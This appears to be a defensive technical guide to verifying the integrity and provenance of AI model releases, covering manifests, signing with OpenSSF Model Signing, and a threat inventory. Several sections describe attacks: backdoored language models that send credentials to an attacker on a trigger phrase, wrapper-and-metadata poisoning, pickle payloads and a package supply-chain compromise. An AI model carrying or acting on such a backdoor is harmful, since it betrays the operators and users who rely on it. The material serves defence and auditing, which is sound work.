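# Keeping AI models unaltered and traceable from release to deployment

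## What unaltered transport and traceable history mean for a model

An AI model is stored as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Smaller files hold the settings and text-handling rules that a computer needs to run the model. The files pass through upload tools, public hubs, mirrors, conversion programs and company storage on their way from the developer's training cluster to the server where the model answers users, and people at every stop can copy, edit or replace them. Model integrity and provenance is the part of computer security that deals with whether the files that run are the files the developer released, and how those files came to be. Most of its methods come from ordinary software, where publishers have long signed their programs.

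Models are harder to check than programs because nobody can read them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates "symbolic" artifacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, from "trained" artifacts, such as weights. A reviewer can work out how a symbolic artifact behaves by inspecting it, but this doesn't work for trained ones. Someone who alters a few thousand weights leaves no suspicious line for a reviewer to find. Comparing a model with a known original therefore replaces much of the checking that code review does for other software.

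### The files in a release

A model release is the full set of files needed to run a model as intended: weights, configuration, tokenizer, prompt template, adapters and any code shipped with them. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists the files of one release, a copy of a Meta chat model with 70 billion weights. The weights are split across thirty files, nearly all between 4.3 and 4.7 GB. At 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so 70 billion take about 140 GB. A copy of a related model on the data host Oxen.ai, *Llama-3-1-70B-Instruct*, totals 141.1 GB.

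The other files are much smaller. A 58 KB index maps each block of weights to its file. config.json (873 bytes) describes the architecture, and generation_config.json (189 bytes) sets defaults for how the model picks the next piece of text. Four tokenizer files control how software splits text into tokens, the numbered pieces that the model reads.

A file's size is a poor guide to its importance. The prompt template arranges a conversation into the single string that the model receives, and a format other than the one used in training usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", according to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*. The template can also be easy to miss because it may be in its own file or in a field inside tokenizer_config.json. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* advises customers to choose one of the two. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights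 trained on top of a base model, need the exact base they were trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that their behaviour on any other version is undefined.

An operator could have an exact copy of every released file and still run a system that differs from the one the developers intended, because some of what shapes the output lies outside the folder. For example, the openly documented Swiss model described in swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509* relies on a separate library, Transformers (version 4.56.0 or later), for the code that defines its structure. The developers recommend a sampling temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the choice of words) of 0.8, but the server example on the same page uses 0.5. They offer no output filter for personal data at present, but strongly advise users to download one from the page every six months and apply it.

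### From training cluster to server

Apertus also shows the route a release of about 140 GB takes. The Swiss AI team trained it on a cluster of 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs), so the team and the cluster's operator were the first to hold the weights. The team then uploaded a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, to Hugging Face, the main public hub for open models. Intermediate checkpoints are on other branches of the same repository, so one repository name covers many different sets of weights.

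The server operator handles the model next. The page's start commands for vLLM and SGLang, two common serving programs, identify the model as "swiss-ai/Apertus-70B-2509" and give no version or other identifier. The server downloads whatever files that name points to at the time, keeps a local copy and loads the weights into GPU memory. NVIDIA says a Llama model of the same size needs at least 138 GB of memory with 16-bit weights and 69 GB with 8-bit weights. An operator short of memory may therefore serve a quantized copy, which is smaller because it stores the weights at lower numerical precision, and its weight files will not match the original's.

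Other releases pass through more parties. In April 2025, when Google explained why it had helped build a tool for signing models, it described three stages that different teams or companies usually handle: one trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it for a task, and a third embeds it in an application. The model passes through a hub between each stage and the next. Mirrors add more steps. NVIDIA's catalogue offers Meta's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. On Hugging Face, the DJ-Research account redistributes an earlier Llama as *Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct* and describes the weights as "unmodified".

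The original release can also change after publication. Protect AI reproduces a change list for a Llama repository that includes edits to config.json, tokenizer_config.json and generation_config.json, and a correction to a chat template that ignored one of its own settings. These look like honest repairs, but two operators who downloaded "the same model" before and after such an edit hold different releases. Hubs record these changes. The file listing for a smaller Apertus model, swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.1-4B*, shows seven changes, including a later update to config.json, and an identifier for the latest one. A start command that contains only the model's name does not use that record.

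### The two requirements

Two sentences state what has to hold, each in a form that someone can test.

1. Transport integrity: the files loaded for use are byte for byte the files that the named party released.
2. Causal traceability: for anything running, an investigator can list and check every input and step that produced it, and for any input can find every deployment that it affected.

An auditor tests unaltered transport by comparing each loaded file with the developer's list. Any altered, missing or extra file is a failure. To test traceable history, the auditor picks a running model and asks for its full ancestry, then picks a dataset and asks for every system descended from it. Tracing a dataset's descendants is the harder task today. After researchers found child abuse images in the LAION-5B image dataset in 2023, they recommended withdrawing models trained on it, but Cesarano and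 Monperrus point out that no software connected the dataset to its descendants. Causal traceability also includes using the same records to tie a change in a model's behaviour to the change that caused it.

Neither "transport integrity" nor "causal traceability" is an established term. "Transport integrity" combines two properties that security engineers usually distinguish: integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with something, and authenticity, which means that it comes from the party named. An unaltered download from an impostor has integrity but not authenticity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses integrity more broadly to cover computation as well. In this sense, a remote user wants assurance that the server ran the program its operator claims. Checking the files on disk isn't enough to show this. The usual evidence is remote attestation, a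 hardware-signed report of which software, and possibly which model, was loaded in a protected environment.

The second requirement corresponds to provenance and lineage, which overlap heavily. The glossary entry *provenance* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in one sense as the chronology of a component's "origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" and in another as just metadata about the source of data. *Data Lineage and Data Provenance* (Shared Assessments, 2020) describes lineage as tracking data from its source through its changes and movements, then explains provenance in almost the same words. The nearest match is what Cesarano and Monperrus call traceability, the ability to enumerate and verify all of an artifact's ancestors and descendants. They represent this history as a lineage graph, whose nodes are artifacts such as datasets and models and whose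 edges are the steps that derived one from another. They treat linking behaviour to causes separately, as "observability". An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system, supplies some of the nodes but, in their judgement, not the edges.

### Digests, signatures and logs

Both requirements rest on a small set of tools from cryptography.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
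|---|---|---|
| Hash function | A procedure that turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, such that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same value | SHA-256 reduces a 4.58 GB weight file to 64 characters |
| Digest | The value that a hash function produces for one file | Change one byte of config.json and its digest no longer matches |
| Manifest | A list of the files in a release with the digest of each | 42 lines for the Llama folder described above |
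| Digital signature | A value computed with a private key, which anyone can check with the matching public key | The developer signs the manifest; if someone then edits a line, the check fails |
| Certificate | A signed statement by a trusted authority that a public key belongs to a certain identity | "This key belongs to the release team at example.org" |
| Attestation | A signed statement about an artifact, such as who built it, from what and how | "Server B made this file from checkpoint C with script D" |
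| Transparency log | A public, append-only record of signatures or statements, in which later removal or alteration is detectable | An entry shows which identity signed this digest, and when |

To check a release, the user's software computes the digest of every file and compares it with the manifest, then checks the signature on the manifest with the public key, and finally checks the certificate to learn whose key it is. Google recommends keyless signing, in which the signer uses a short-lived key tied to a login identity and records the signature in a public transparency log, so nobody has to guard a long-term key. A dishonest signer could still sign two versions and give them to different people. The log would show both signatures publicly, but someone would have to look for them, so Google's claim that the log guarantees every user the same model is a little too strong.

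A provenance record is an attestation or other document that describes where an artifact came from and which steps produced it. Provenance records need protection too, because an intruder who can replace a model may also be able to rewrite its history. The US government control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04* calls for organizations to prevent and monitor unauthorized changes to these records.

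A digest is only as trustworthy as its source. Hugging Face's *Llama-3-70B / model-00001-of-00030.safetensors* lists a 4.58 GB weight file and its SHA-256 digest, which begins 4f104f14. A user named v2ray, not Meta, uploaded the file. If a downloaded copy gives the same digest, the downloader knows that the file arrived as v2ray uploaded it. This rules out a broken transfer or a disk error, but it does not show that v2ray's file is identical to Meta's. It also offers no protection against an attacker who controls the page, who could replace both the file and the digest.

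The user has to get the expected digest by a route the attacker does not control, such as a signature checked against an identity learned elsewhere. With digests from Meta, anyone could check the claim that the DJ-Research copy is "unmodified" in the time it takes to read 140 GB from disk. An operator with a trustworthy digest can also use it in place of the model's name, which is called digest pinning, and the server will then reject anything else. Pinning also helps against a rollback attack, in which someone serves an older version whose signature is still valid.

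### Test results belong to one checkpoint

Safety decisions about a model rely on tests of a particular set of weights in a particular configuration. If the deployed files differ from those tested, the results may not apply to them.

Two reports by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, show how much a model's capabilities can change while its name stays the same. AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The model could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves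 industrial control equipment. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, two equally able checkpoints would show a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so the first simulation is weak evidence by itself. The second points the same way, however, and AISI concluded that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what it can do.

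Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that two checkpoints went by the name Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners on April 7, and that some published test results came from the early one. Epoch AI attributes the "Cooling Tower" successes to the April version. If that is right, AISI's first figures came from different weights than the partners received. Epoch AI also traces part of the public argument over whether Mythos Preview outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to this confusion, because the early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. A digest of the weights published beside each score would have shown which checkpoint was tested.

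Configuration matters in the same way. In a different AISI test set, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. Because the limit changed the same model's measured ability, a record that ties a test result to a model should include the settings as well as the digest of the weights.

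### An authentic model need not be a safe one

All of these checks begin at signing. Google says signing gives users grounds for trust, assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger. The developer unknowingly signs the compromised model. Every digest matches, every signature verifies, and the attestations correctly name the cluster that produced the file.

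Ordinary software can also be checked by rebuilding it from source and comparing digests. This fails for trained weights because the order in which processors finish their work varies from run to run, and rounding differences build up over millions of steps. Even without tampering, two runs of the same procedure end in different weights, so a mismatch does not prove that anyone altered them. Deterministic steps, such as many format conversions, can still be checked by re-derivation, which means repeating a step from its recorded inputs and checking that the output has the same digest. Cesarano and Monperrus propose verifying those steps this way and relying on attestations only for the training step.

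Clean training would not settle how a model will behave either. AISI tested a genuine model, obtained for the purpose, and it took over a simulated company network. A valid signature lets an operator establish that the files come from Anthropic, Meta or the Swiss AI team, but the operator has to test those same files to learn what the model will do when it runs.

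## List the files to protect and the threats to them

Before testing the files that will run, an operator needs a list of them. The list should include every file and setting that could change the model's answers if it alone were edited. Most of these are in the release folder, but teams tend to leave out the ones in the server's start command or in another team's code.

### The inventory

| Item | What a change can do | Where to look |
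|---|---|---|
| Weights and their index | Alter anything the model does | Release folder |
| Model configuration | Make the software build a different network from the same weights | Release folder |
| Tokenizer | Turn the same text into different tokens | Release folder |
| Prompt template | Drop, add or reorder instructions before the model receives them | Its own file, a tokenizer field or a server option |
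| Generation settings | Change how random the answers are, how long they run and where they stop | Release folder, start command and each request |
| Adapters | Alter behaviour as much as new weights would | Often a separate repository |
| Loading and serving code | Do anything the server has permission to do | Release folder, installed packages, container image |
| System prompt, filters and wrapper code | Change the question on its way in or the answer on its way out | The application's source code |
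| Document index | Put different facts in front of the model | A database, which may update every day |

The last two rows belong more to the application than to the release. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. Wrapper code is the program around the model that assembles the prompt and formats the answer. Some applications also search an index of documents and add what they find to the prompt.

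A file in the release sets the default generation settings, but the start command can override them, and an individual request can usually override both. An inventory that includes only the file may list settings that are not in use, so the operator should record the values that apply after any overrides.

Some items only work in pairs. One pair is an adapter and its base model. Cesarano and Monperrus point to another, a document index and the embedding model that built it. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning. No package manager enforces these pairings, so a team could replace the embedding model, see no error, and retrieve the wrong documents from then on. The inventory should therefore list each adapter or index with the digest of the model it depends on.

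Most of a complete list would be code. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects that together make up an AI system and found 4,664 direct dependencies, which in turn pulled in 11,508 packages. Their set includes data collection and training, so a server alone needs fewer, but probably still more than anyone would list by hand. Many operators already ship a server as a container image, which bundles the program with its libraries, so one digest covers all of it.

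### Weight files that run code

PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has long saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the objects, and these can include calls to almost any function on the machine. Loading a stranger's pickle file therefore means running a program the stranger wrote. That program can do damage before the model produces any output, even if the weights themselves are fine.

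Safetensors, the format of the Llama weight files described earlier, is designed to avoid this. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format can't express a function call, so a file can't use one to make the loader run code.

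This only makes the weight file safe to open. The weights may still encode harmful behaviour, and the same folder may contain Python scripts that the loader runs if the user allows it. A malicious configuration file can be enough to trigger code during loading, without any change to the model file, according to earlier research cited by Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*.

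Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024, researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face contained code that would run on any machine that loaded them. The files of every one of these models would have matched the digests on the hub.

Security companies now scan the hub for such files, but many developers seem to ignore the warnings. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026 for pickle payloads and other threats. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in the code of at least one project, with more than 21,000 mentions across over 5,000 repositories. One flagged sentiment classifier had over 655,000 downloads, and some of the 24 models fine-tuned from it kept the unsafe format.

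These figures measure exposure, not harm. The search matched names in source code, which does not show that anyone ran the code, and a scanner's flag can be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also analysed how 1,156 Python files used the models and found no recurring pattern that verified a model's origin. Their method picks out common patterns, so it could miss a check that only a few projects perform. Still, the result suggests that such checks are rare.

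Scanners miss things too. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which hidden pickle payloads got past current detection tools, and security researchers at F5 Labs warn against treating a hub's scan as a guarantee. Refusing pickle files altogether is simpler. If a model is available only as a pickle file, the operator can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

### Threats and the checks that catch them

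| Threat | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption | A download stops early or a disk returns a wrong byte | Compare each file's digest with the manifest |
| Replacement in storage | An intruder with write access to a mirror swaps a weight file | Compare digests with a signed manifest, which the intruder cannot rewrite |
| Re-pointed name | A model's name now leads to other files | Digest pinning |
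| Older version | A server offers last year's release, with its valid signature | Pin the current digest or enforce a minimum version |
| Altered configuration | Someone edits the prompt template and leaves the weights alone | Use a manifest that covers every file, and reject missing or extra ones |
| Compromised build pipeline | An intruder uses the developer's own tools or passwords to publish a bad version | Check the build attestation and compare the package with its source |
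| Harm introduced before signing | The signer, or someone with access to the training data, plants a backdoor | No integrity check; behavioural tests may find it, and provenance records show who was responsible |
| Change after loading | A memory error or an intruder alters weights in the running server | Repeated checks on the running model, since the files on disk still match |

A digest is most useful against small, deliberate edits, which behavioural tests are likely to miss. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe in which changing only about 0.02% of a model's parameters created a lasting backdoor. Anyone who compared the altered file's digest with the original's would detect that edit immediately. In the same article, Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly advise companies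 to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk.

Taking over an abandoned account name and registering a name that resembles a popular one look alike to the user, but they need different checks. Unit 42, a security research group, drew attention to the first threat in 2025. If the owner of an account deletes it and the hub lets somebody else register the name, every start command that contains the old name will fetch whatever the new owner uploads. An operator who pinned the original digest would get an error instead. Pinning doesn't stop the second threat, because a user who picks the impostor's page will pin the impostor's digest. That user needs a signature from an identity they learned from a source other than that page.

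### A stolen password in the release pipeline

LiteLLM is a Python package that sends an application's requests to different AI models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two versions of the package that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

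The attacker got into LiteLLM's automated build system through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that the system ran without pinning its version, according to LiteLLM's founders in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so when a compromised copy of Trivy ran, it could read those passwords. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces bad releases of a second package, telnyx, to the same kind of exposure.

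According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), initial evidence suggests that the attacker bypassed the official workflow and uploaded the bad versions directly to PyPI. The company found no malicious code in the main branch of its source repository. Cesarano and Monperrus present the attack as a case of a compromised pipeline. The stolen credentials did come from a compromised pipeline, but it probably did not build the bad versions.

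The difference determines which checks would have worked. Checking the digest on PyPI would not have helped, because it matched the bad package. The package would have had no attestation from the official build system, so a user who required one would have rejected it. Comparing the package with the source code would also have exposed the tampering. LiteLLM later made this comparison for 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images, and all of them matched. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe without any of these checks, as were users of the official container image, which pins its dependencies.

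An attack on Ultralytics, a computer vision package, is closer to a true pipeline compromise. PyPI reports that the attackers took over the project's automated workflows on GitHub and then its publishing token. A package built inside a hijacked workflow can have an accurate attestation, because the official system built it. To catch the compromise, a reviewer has to examine the inputs and steps the attestation lists.

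LiteLLM now signs its container images and plans to replace its stored passwords with short-lived credentials. Both changes are useful, but a signature protects against this kind of theft only if the build steps can't access the signing key. A key in the same environment would have leaked with everything else.

The incident also matters to teams whose model files were never touched, because the malware collected cloud credentials and Kubernetes tokens, which control access to servers and storage. A thief who stole these through a compromised package in the serving code could use them to replace the weights in a company's own storage.

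### Signing the weights and leaving out the rest

A team might sign its weights but treat the template and configuration as ordinary text that anyone can edit. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built an attack that left the model unchanged and altered only the wrapper code and a metadata file, a settings file that tells the wrapper how to format or route answers. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the metadata file contained values computed from it. When the two files matched, the wrapper changed the model's answer before the user saw it. A scanner that inspects one file at a time would find little, because neither file does anything suspicious without the other.

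Arif and colleagues ran the attack with fifteen language and vision-language models, including Llama, Qwen, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For safety, they put only a harmless banner or disclaimer in the altered answers.

| Measurement | Result across the fifteen models |
|---|---|
| Hidden switch worked as designed | Every time |
| Altered answer visible, no defence | 90% to 100% |
| Altered answer visible, after a file scanner or prompt filter | 66% to 80% |
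| Altered answer visible, weights signed but wrapper and metadata unsigned | 73% to 82% |
| Added response time | Under 0.5% on average |

Scores on six of seven standard tests changed by less than two percentage points, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the attack either.

The number of models tested adds less evidence than it appears to, because the switch is a few lines of ordinary code that run after the model has finished. It would therefore work with any model, as Arif and colleagues acknowledge. The row on partial signing is also odd, because the altered answers became less visible when it was in place, even though a signature check that doesn't cover the wrapper can't hide a banner. Arif and colleagues attribute values below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering, which doesn't explain why signing the weights would lower them. I would not rely on those percentages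 to compare defences.

The attack as implemented also needs a secret key on the server where the wrapper runs. An outsider would have to get the key onto that server, but a malicious contractor or employee could easily put it there.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on these numbers. Arif and colleagues state that their attack fails "by construction" if the defender signs the whole bundle, including wrapper code and metadata, and verifies it when the model runs. They add that publishers on open hubs rarely do this. For deployments where the wrapper may change after release, they propose a filter that compares the live wrapper with a trusted digest before each answer and logs the result. In their tests, the filter stopped the attack and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Neither the filter nor a signature on the full bundle helps if the trusted copy is itself malicious.

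### Backdoors that the signer put there

On October 6, 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery showed how cheaply someone can make a malicious copy of a model. Its *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes adding a backdoor to a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The training run took about two and a half hours on one rented GPU and cost about $8. The team then used the altered model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model handled normal requests properly but sent the project's credentials to an outside server when a chosen phrase appeared.

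The backdoor fired on all 50 test prompts that contained the phrase, and the model chose the right action on all 50 that did not. With samples of this size, the true rates could be as low as about 93%. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, altering just 15 of 1,500 examples produced a backdoor that fired between 75% and 98% of the time across three training runs. The model's accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99% or above.

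Alibaba's digest would show that this copy is not the original, but often not whether it has a backdoor, because many people download altered copies on purpose. The "abliterated" models in ProjectDiscovery's title, for example, are copies that someone has altered to remove the tendency to refuse requests. Copies without a backdoor would also fail to match the digest. A valid signature from the copy's maker would help an operator decide whether to trust that person, and would help an investigator afterwards, but it would not reveal the backdoor.

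The attacker can also control content outside the model's files. ProjectDiscovery's model held only a web address, and the harmful instructions were on the page at that address. Whoever controls that page can change the attack months later without altering the model. Limits on what an agent may download and run would stop this version of the attack, even if nobody had found the backdoor.

Testing a model before deployment can also miss a backdoor that works only after the model is adapted. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers that other people would later adapt to their own tasks. The adaptation method, visual prompt learning, leaves the weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels to put around each image. The backdoor needs both this border and the attacker's trigger. In one test, it fooled the adapted model 98.66% of the time. Help Net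 Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that in one test without the adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same as for a clean model.

Yang and colleagues tested six published defences. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. A third, MNTD, detected the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use. These results come from image classifiers with tens of millions of weights and may not apply to language models. The attacker has to supply the model and know roughly what the victim will use it for, and Help Net Security reports no known case outside the laboratory.

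In this scenario, every file is exactly as the provider released it, and a test of the downloaded model is accurate for that version. The backdoor becomes usable when the victim adapts the model. Operators who adapt a model should therefore add the adaptation to the inventory and repeat their safety tests on the adapted model.

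## Hash and sign the release

Once the inventory is complete, the developer can compute a digest for every file in the release and sign the list of digests. NVIDIA and IBM do this for their models with OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced the format on June 25, 2025. The usual tool for it is model-signing, a Python package maintained by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software.

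OMS signs one list for the whole release instead of signing each file. If each file had its own signature, someone could put last year's configuration beside this year's weights and every file would still verify. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) also describes this weakness. The signature goes into its own file, model.sig by default, so the developer doesn't have to alter the model's files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), rejects the alternative of building signatures into every model format as unworkable, because the number of formats keeps growing.

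### From files to a signed bundle

1. The tool computes the SHA-256 digest of each file.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest, and hashes all the digests together into one root hash for the release.
3. It places both in an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format for claims about software.
4. It wraps the statement in a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) and signs it. The signature also covers a label for the type of content, so nobody can pass the statement off as another kind of document.
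5. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a Sigstore bundle, a single text file in JSON format.

| Layer | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| In-toto statement | `_type` | Version of the statement format |
| In-toto statement | `subject` | The model's name and root hash |
| In-toto statement | `predicateType` | `model_signing/signature/v1.0`, which identifies the layout of the next field |
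| In-toto statement | `predicate` | `resources`, the list of paths and digests, and `serialization`, the hashing method and ignored paths |
| DSSE envelope | `payload` | The statement, encoded as plain text |
| DSSE envelope | `payloadType` | The label for the type of content |
| DSSE envelope | `signatures` | The signature |
| Sigstore bundle | `mediaType` | Version of the bundle format |
| Sigstore bundle | `verificationMaterial` | A public key, a certificate chain, or a certificate with its log entry |
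| Sigstore bundle | `dsseEnvelope` | The envelope above |

The four statement fields are the ones that *OpenAPI type definition of SLSA* (mlieberman85, 2023) lists as required. hsiangjenli's *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* goes through the code that builds the outer layers.

The descriptions of `subject` in Sigstore's documents conflict. The README in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes it as a list of paths and digests. Sigstore's *model_signing*, which documents the same version, puts the components in the predicate. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a question ralphbean posted on the project's issue tracker, gives the subject as the root hash. A team that writes its own verifier should decode a real `model.sig` before relying on any of these descriptions.

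The root hash is useful by itself because it identifies an entire release in one value. A newer README, *model transparency*, describes a `digest` command that prints a model's digest without signing anything.

### Hashing very large files

Hashing is normally the slowest part of signing because the tool must read every byte. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the tool computes one digest per file by default. It reads each file 1 MB at a time, so it doesn't need to hold the whole model in memory. It can also hash several files at once on different processor cores.

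This works well for a release split into thirty files but is slow for one very large file, because SHA-256 has to process a file in order, with each step using the result of the one before. A 50 GB file, the largest that Hugging Face accepted in April 2025 according to Red Hat, would use only one core. The tool therefore has an option to cut each file into 1 GB pieces, hash them in parallel and list every piece in the manifest. If one core hashes 1 GB per second, 50 GB takes 50 seconds on one core and about 4 seconds on sixteen. Sixteen cores would need the disk to deliver 16 GB per second, so in practice disk speed often sets the limit.

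Splitting files into pieces makes the manifest longer. The Llama release described earlier has 42 files, so its manifest has 42 entries by default and about 160 with the 1 GB option. The tool can instead use BLAKE3, a newer hash function that can divide a single file among cores without the tool cutting it into separately listed pieces. The signer and verifier must use the same hashing method, which the verifier can read from the signature.

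*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on CPUs is still too slow to repeat at every stage of a model's life. It proposes hashing on the GPU with a Merkle tree, in which each digest covers the digests below it, so changing one part requires new digests only along one branch. That would help a team that modifies and re-signs a large model many times a day. The existing tool is probably fast enough for a release that the developer signs once and users check on arrival.

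### One changed byte

Take a release with four files. The digests below are made up and shortened to eight characters.

| Item | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 91c4e07a | 91c4e07a |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | 5be2d913 | 5be2d913 |
| config.json | 0fa87c26 | 0fa87c26 |
| chat_template.jinja | c73d15e8 | 2e90b64f |
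| Root hash | a8164bd0 | 67f3c29e |

The prompt template contains a line that checks whether a message's role `== "system"`. Someone with access to a mirror changes the `==` to `!=`. The line now checks whether the role is not "system", so the template mishandles the operator's standing instructions.

The verifier first checks the signature on the envelope, and the check passes because nobody has touched model.sig. It then hashes the four files again and compares the results with the signed manifest. The hash of chat_template.jinja doesn't match, so the verifier rejects the release even though both weight files are intact.

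Red Hat ran a similar test by deleting config.json from a signed copy of an IBM Granite model, and the tool reported "Signature mismatch". The wording is confusing because the problem was the missing file, not the signature. Version 1.1.0 gives more detail about the cause, according to Sigstore's release notes (*Releases*).

The attacker could also put the new template's digest into model.sig. The files would then match the manifest, but the signature on the envelope would fail because the signed text has changed. The attacker would then have to sign the new manifest with a different key or login. That would make the signature mathematically valid, so verification would catch the change only if the verifier requires a particular signer. In hsiangjenli's trial, verification failed when the command gave Google as the login provider for a signature made through GitHub.

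### Choosing a key

OMS leaves the choice of key to the developer, and the manifest has the same form whichever method signs it.

| Method | What the developer must protect | What the verifier needs | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless | A login account or an automated workflow | The expected identity and login provider | No long-term key to steal, and a public record of each signature |
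| Organisation's certificate | A private key and the authority that issues certificates | The authority's root certificate | Fits systems that many companies already run |
| Bare key pair | A private key | The public key, from a trusted source | Simple, and works without outside services |
| Hardware-held key | A device and its PIN | The public key or a certificate | An intruder cannot copy the key |

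In keyless signing, the developer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the signing tool receives a short-lived token that confirms the account. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the account to a new public key. The tool signs with the matching private key, and Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and the certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for every training pipeline.

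Automated workflows can log in too. On GitHub, a workflow's identity consists of the repository, the workflow file and the branch. So a verifier can require a signature from the release workflow on the main branch and reject one from an experimental branch of the same project.

Keyless signing moves the risk from the key to the account. Anyone who takes over the account can sign in its name, and Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for signatures they don't recognise. Monitoring reveals a rogue insider's signature only after it has been made, so Sigstore overstates the protection when it claims that, with monitoring, the log means such an insider "cannot release new models" as if the company had signed them.

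Certificates suit a company that already issues them to staff and servers. The company can replace a signing key without contacting its users, who only need the root certificate. However, the documented verification command takes a certificate chain but not a signer's name, so the tool may not distinguish the release team from another department with a suitable certificate. The safest option is a separate certificate authority used only for models.

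A bare key contains no name or expiry date, so the verifier has to learn from another source whose key it is. This is reasonable inside one organisation but awkward when the verifiers are thousands of strangers. Since version 1.1.0, the tool can also sign with a key inside a hardware device, through a standard interface called PKCS #11. The private key never leaves the device, which prevents its theft, but an intruder on the connected machine could still use the device to sign something.

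### Offline use, revocation and privacy

Verifying a signature with a public key or a certificate requires no network connection. A machine can also verify keyless signatures offline, since the bundle contains the certificate and a proof that the log includes the entry, but it needs a current copy of Sigstore's public keys. Creating a keyless signature requires a connection to the login provider, Fulcio and Rekor. A company with an isolated network can run its own Fulcio and Rekor and give the tool their addresses and keys in a configuration file.

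Fulcio's certificates expire soon after signing, but the signatures remain verifiable. The time in the log entry shows that the certificate was valid when the developer signed the release.

Software changes are a more practical threat to old signatures. Version 1.0.1 of the tool had to restore support for an experimental signature format that had already reached production systems, reproducing the old behaviour "bug for bug". Version 1.1.0 warns about some older key formats and recommends signing again. Anyone who archives a model for years should keep a working copy of the verifier with it.

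Revocation is the weakest part. The published commands include no step to check whether the developer has withdrawn a signature or certificate, so an operator should assume that the tool doesn't do this. If a developer discovers a backdoor in a signed release, the signature stays valid and the log entry can't be deleted, so the developer has to announce the bad digest and each operator has to block it. CoSAI takes a similar view of signers who make false claims, which is that consumers decide whom they trust and can stop trusting an identity.

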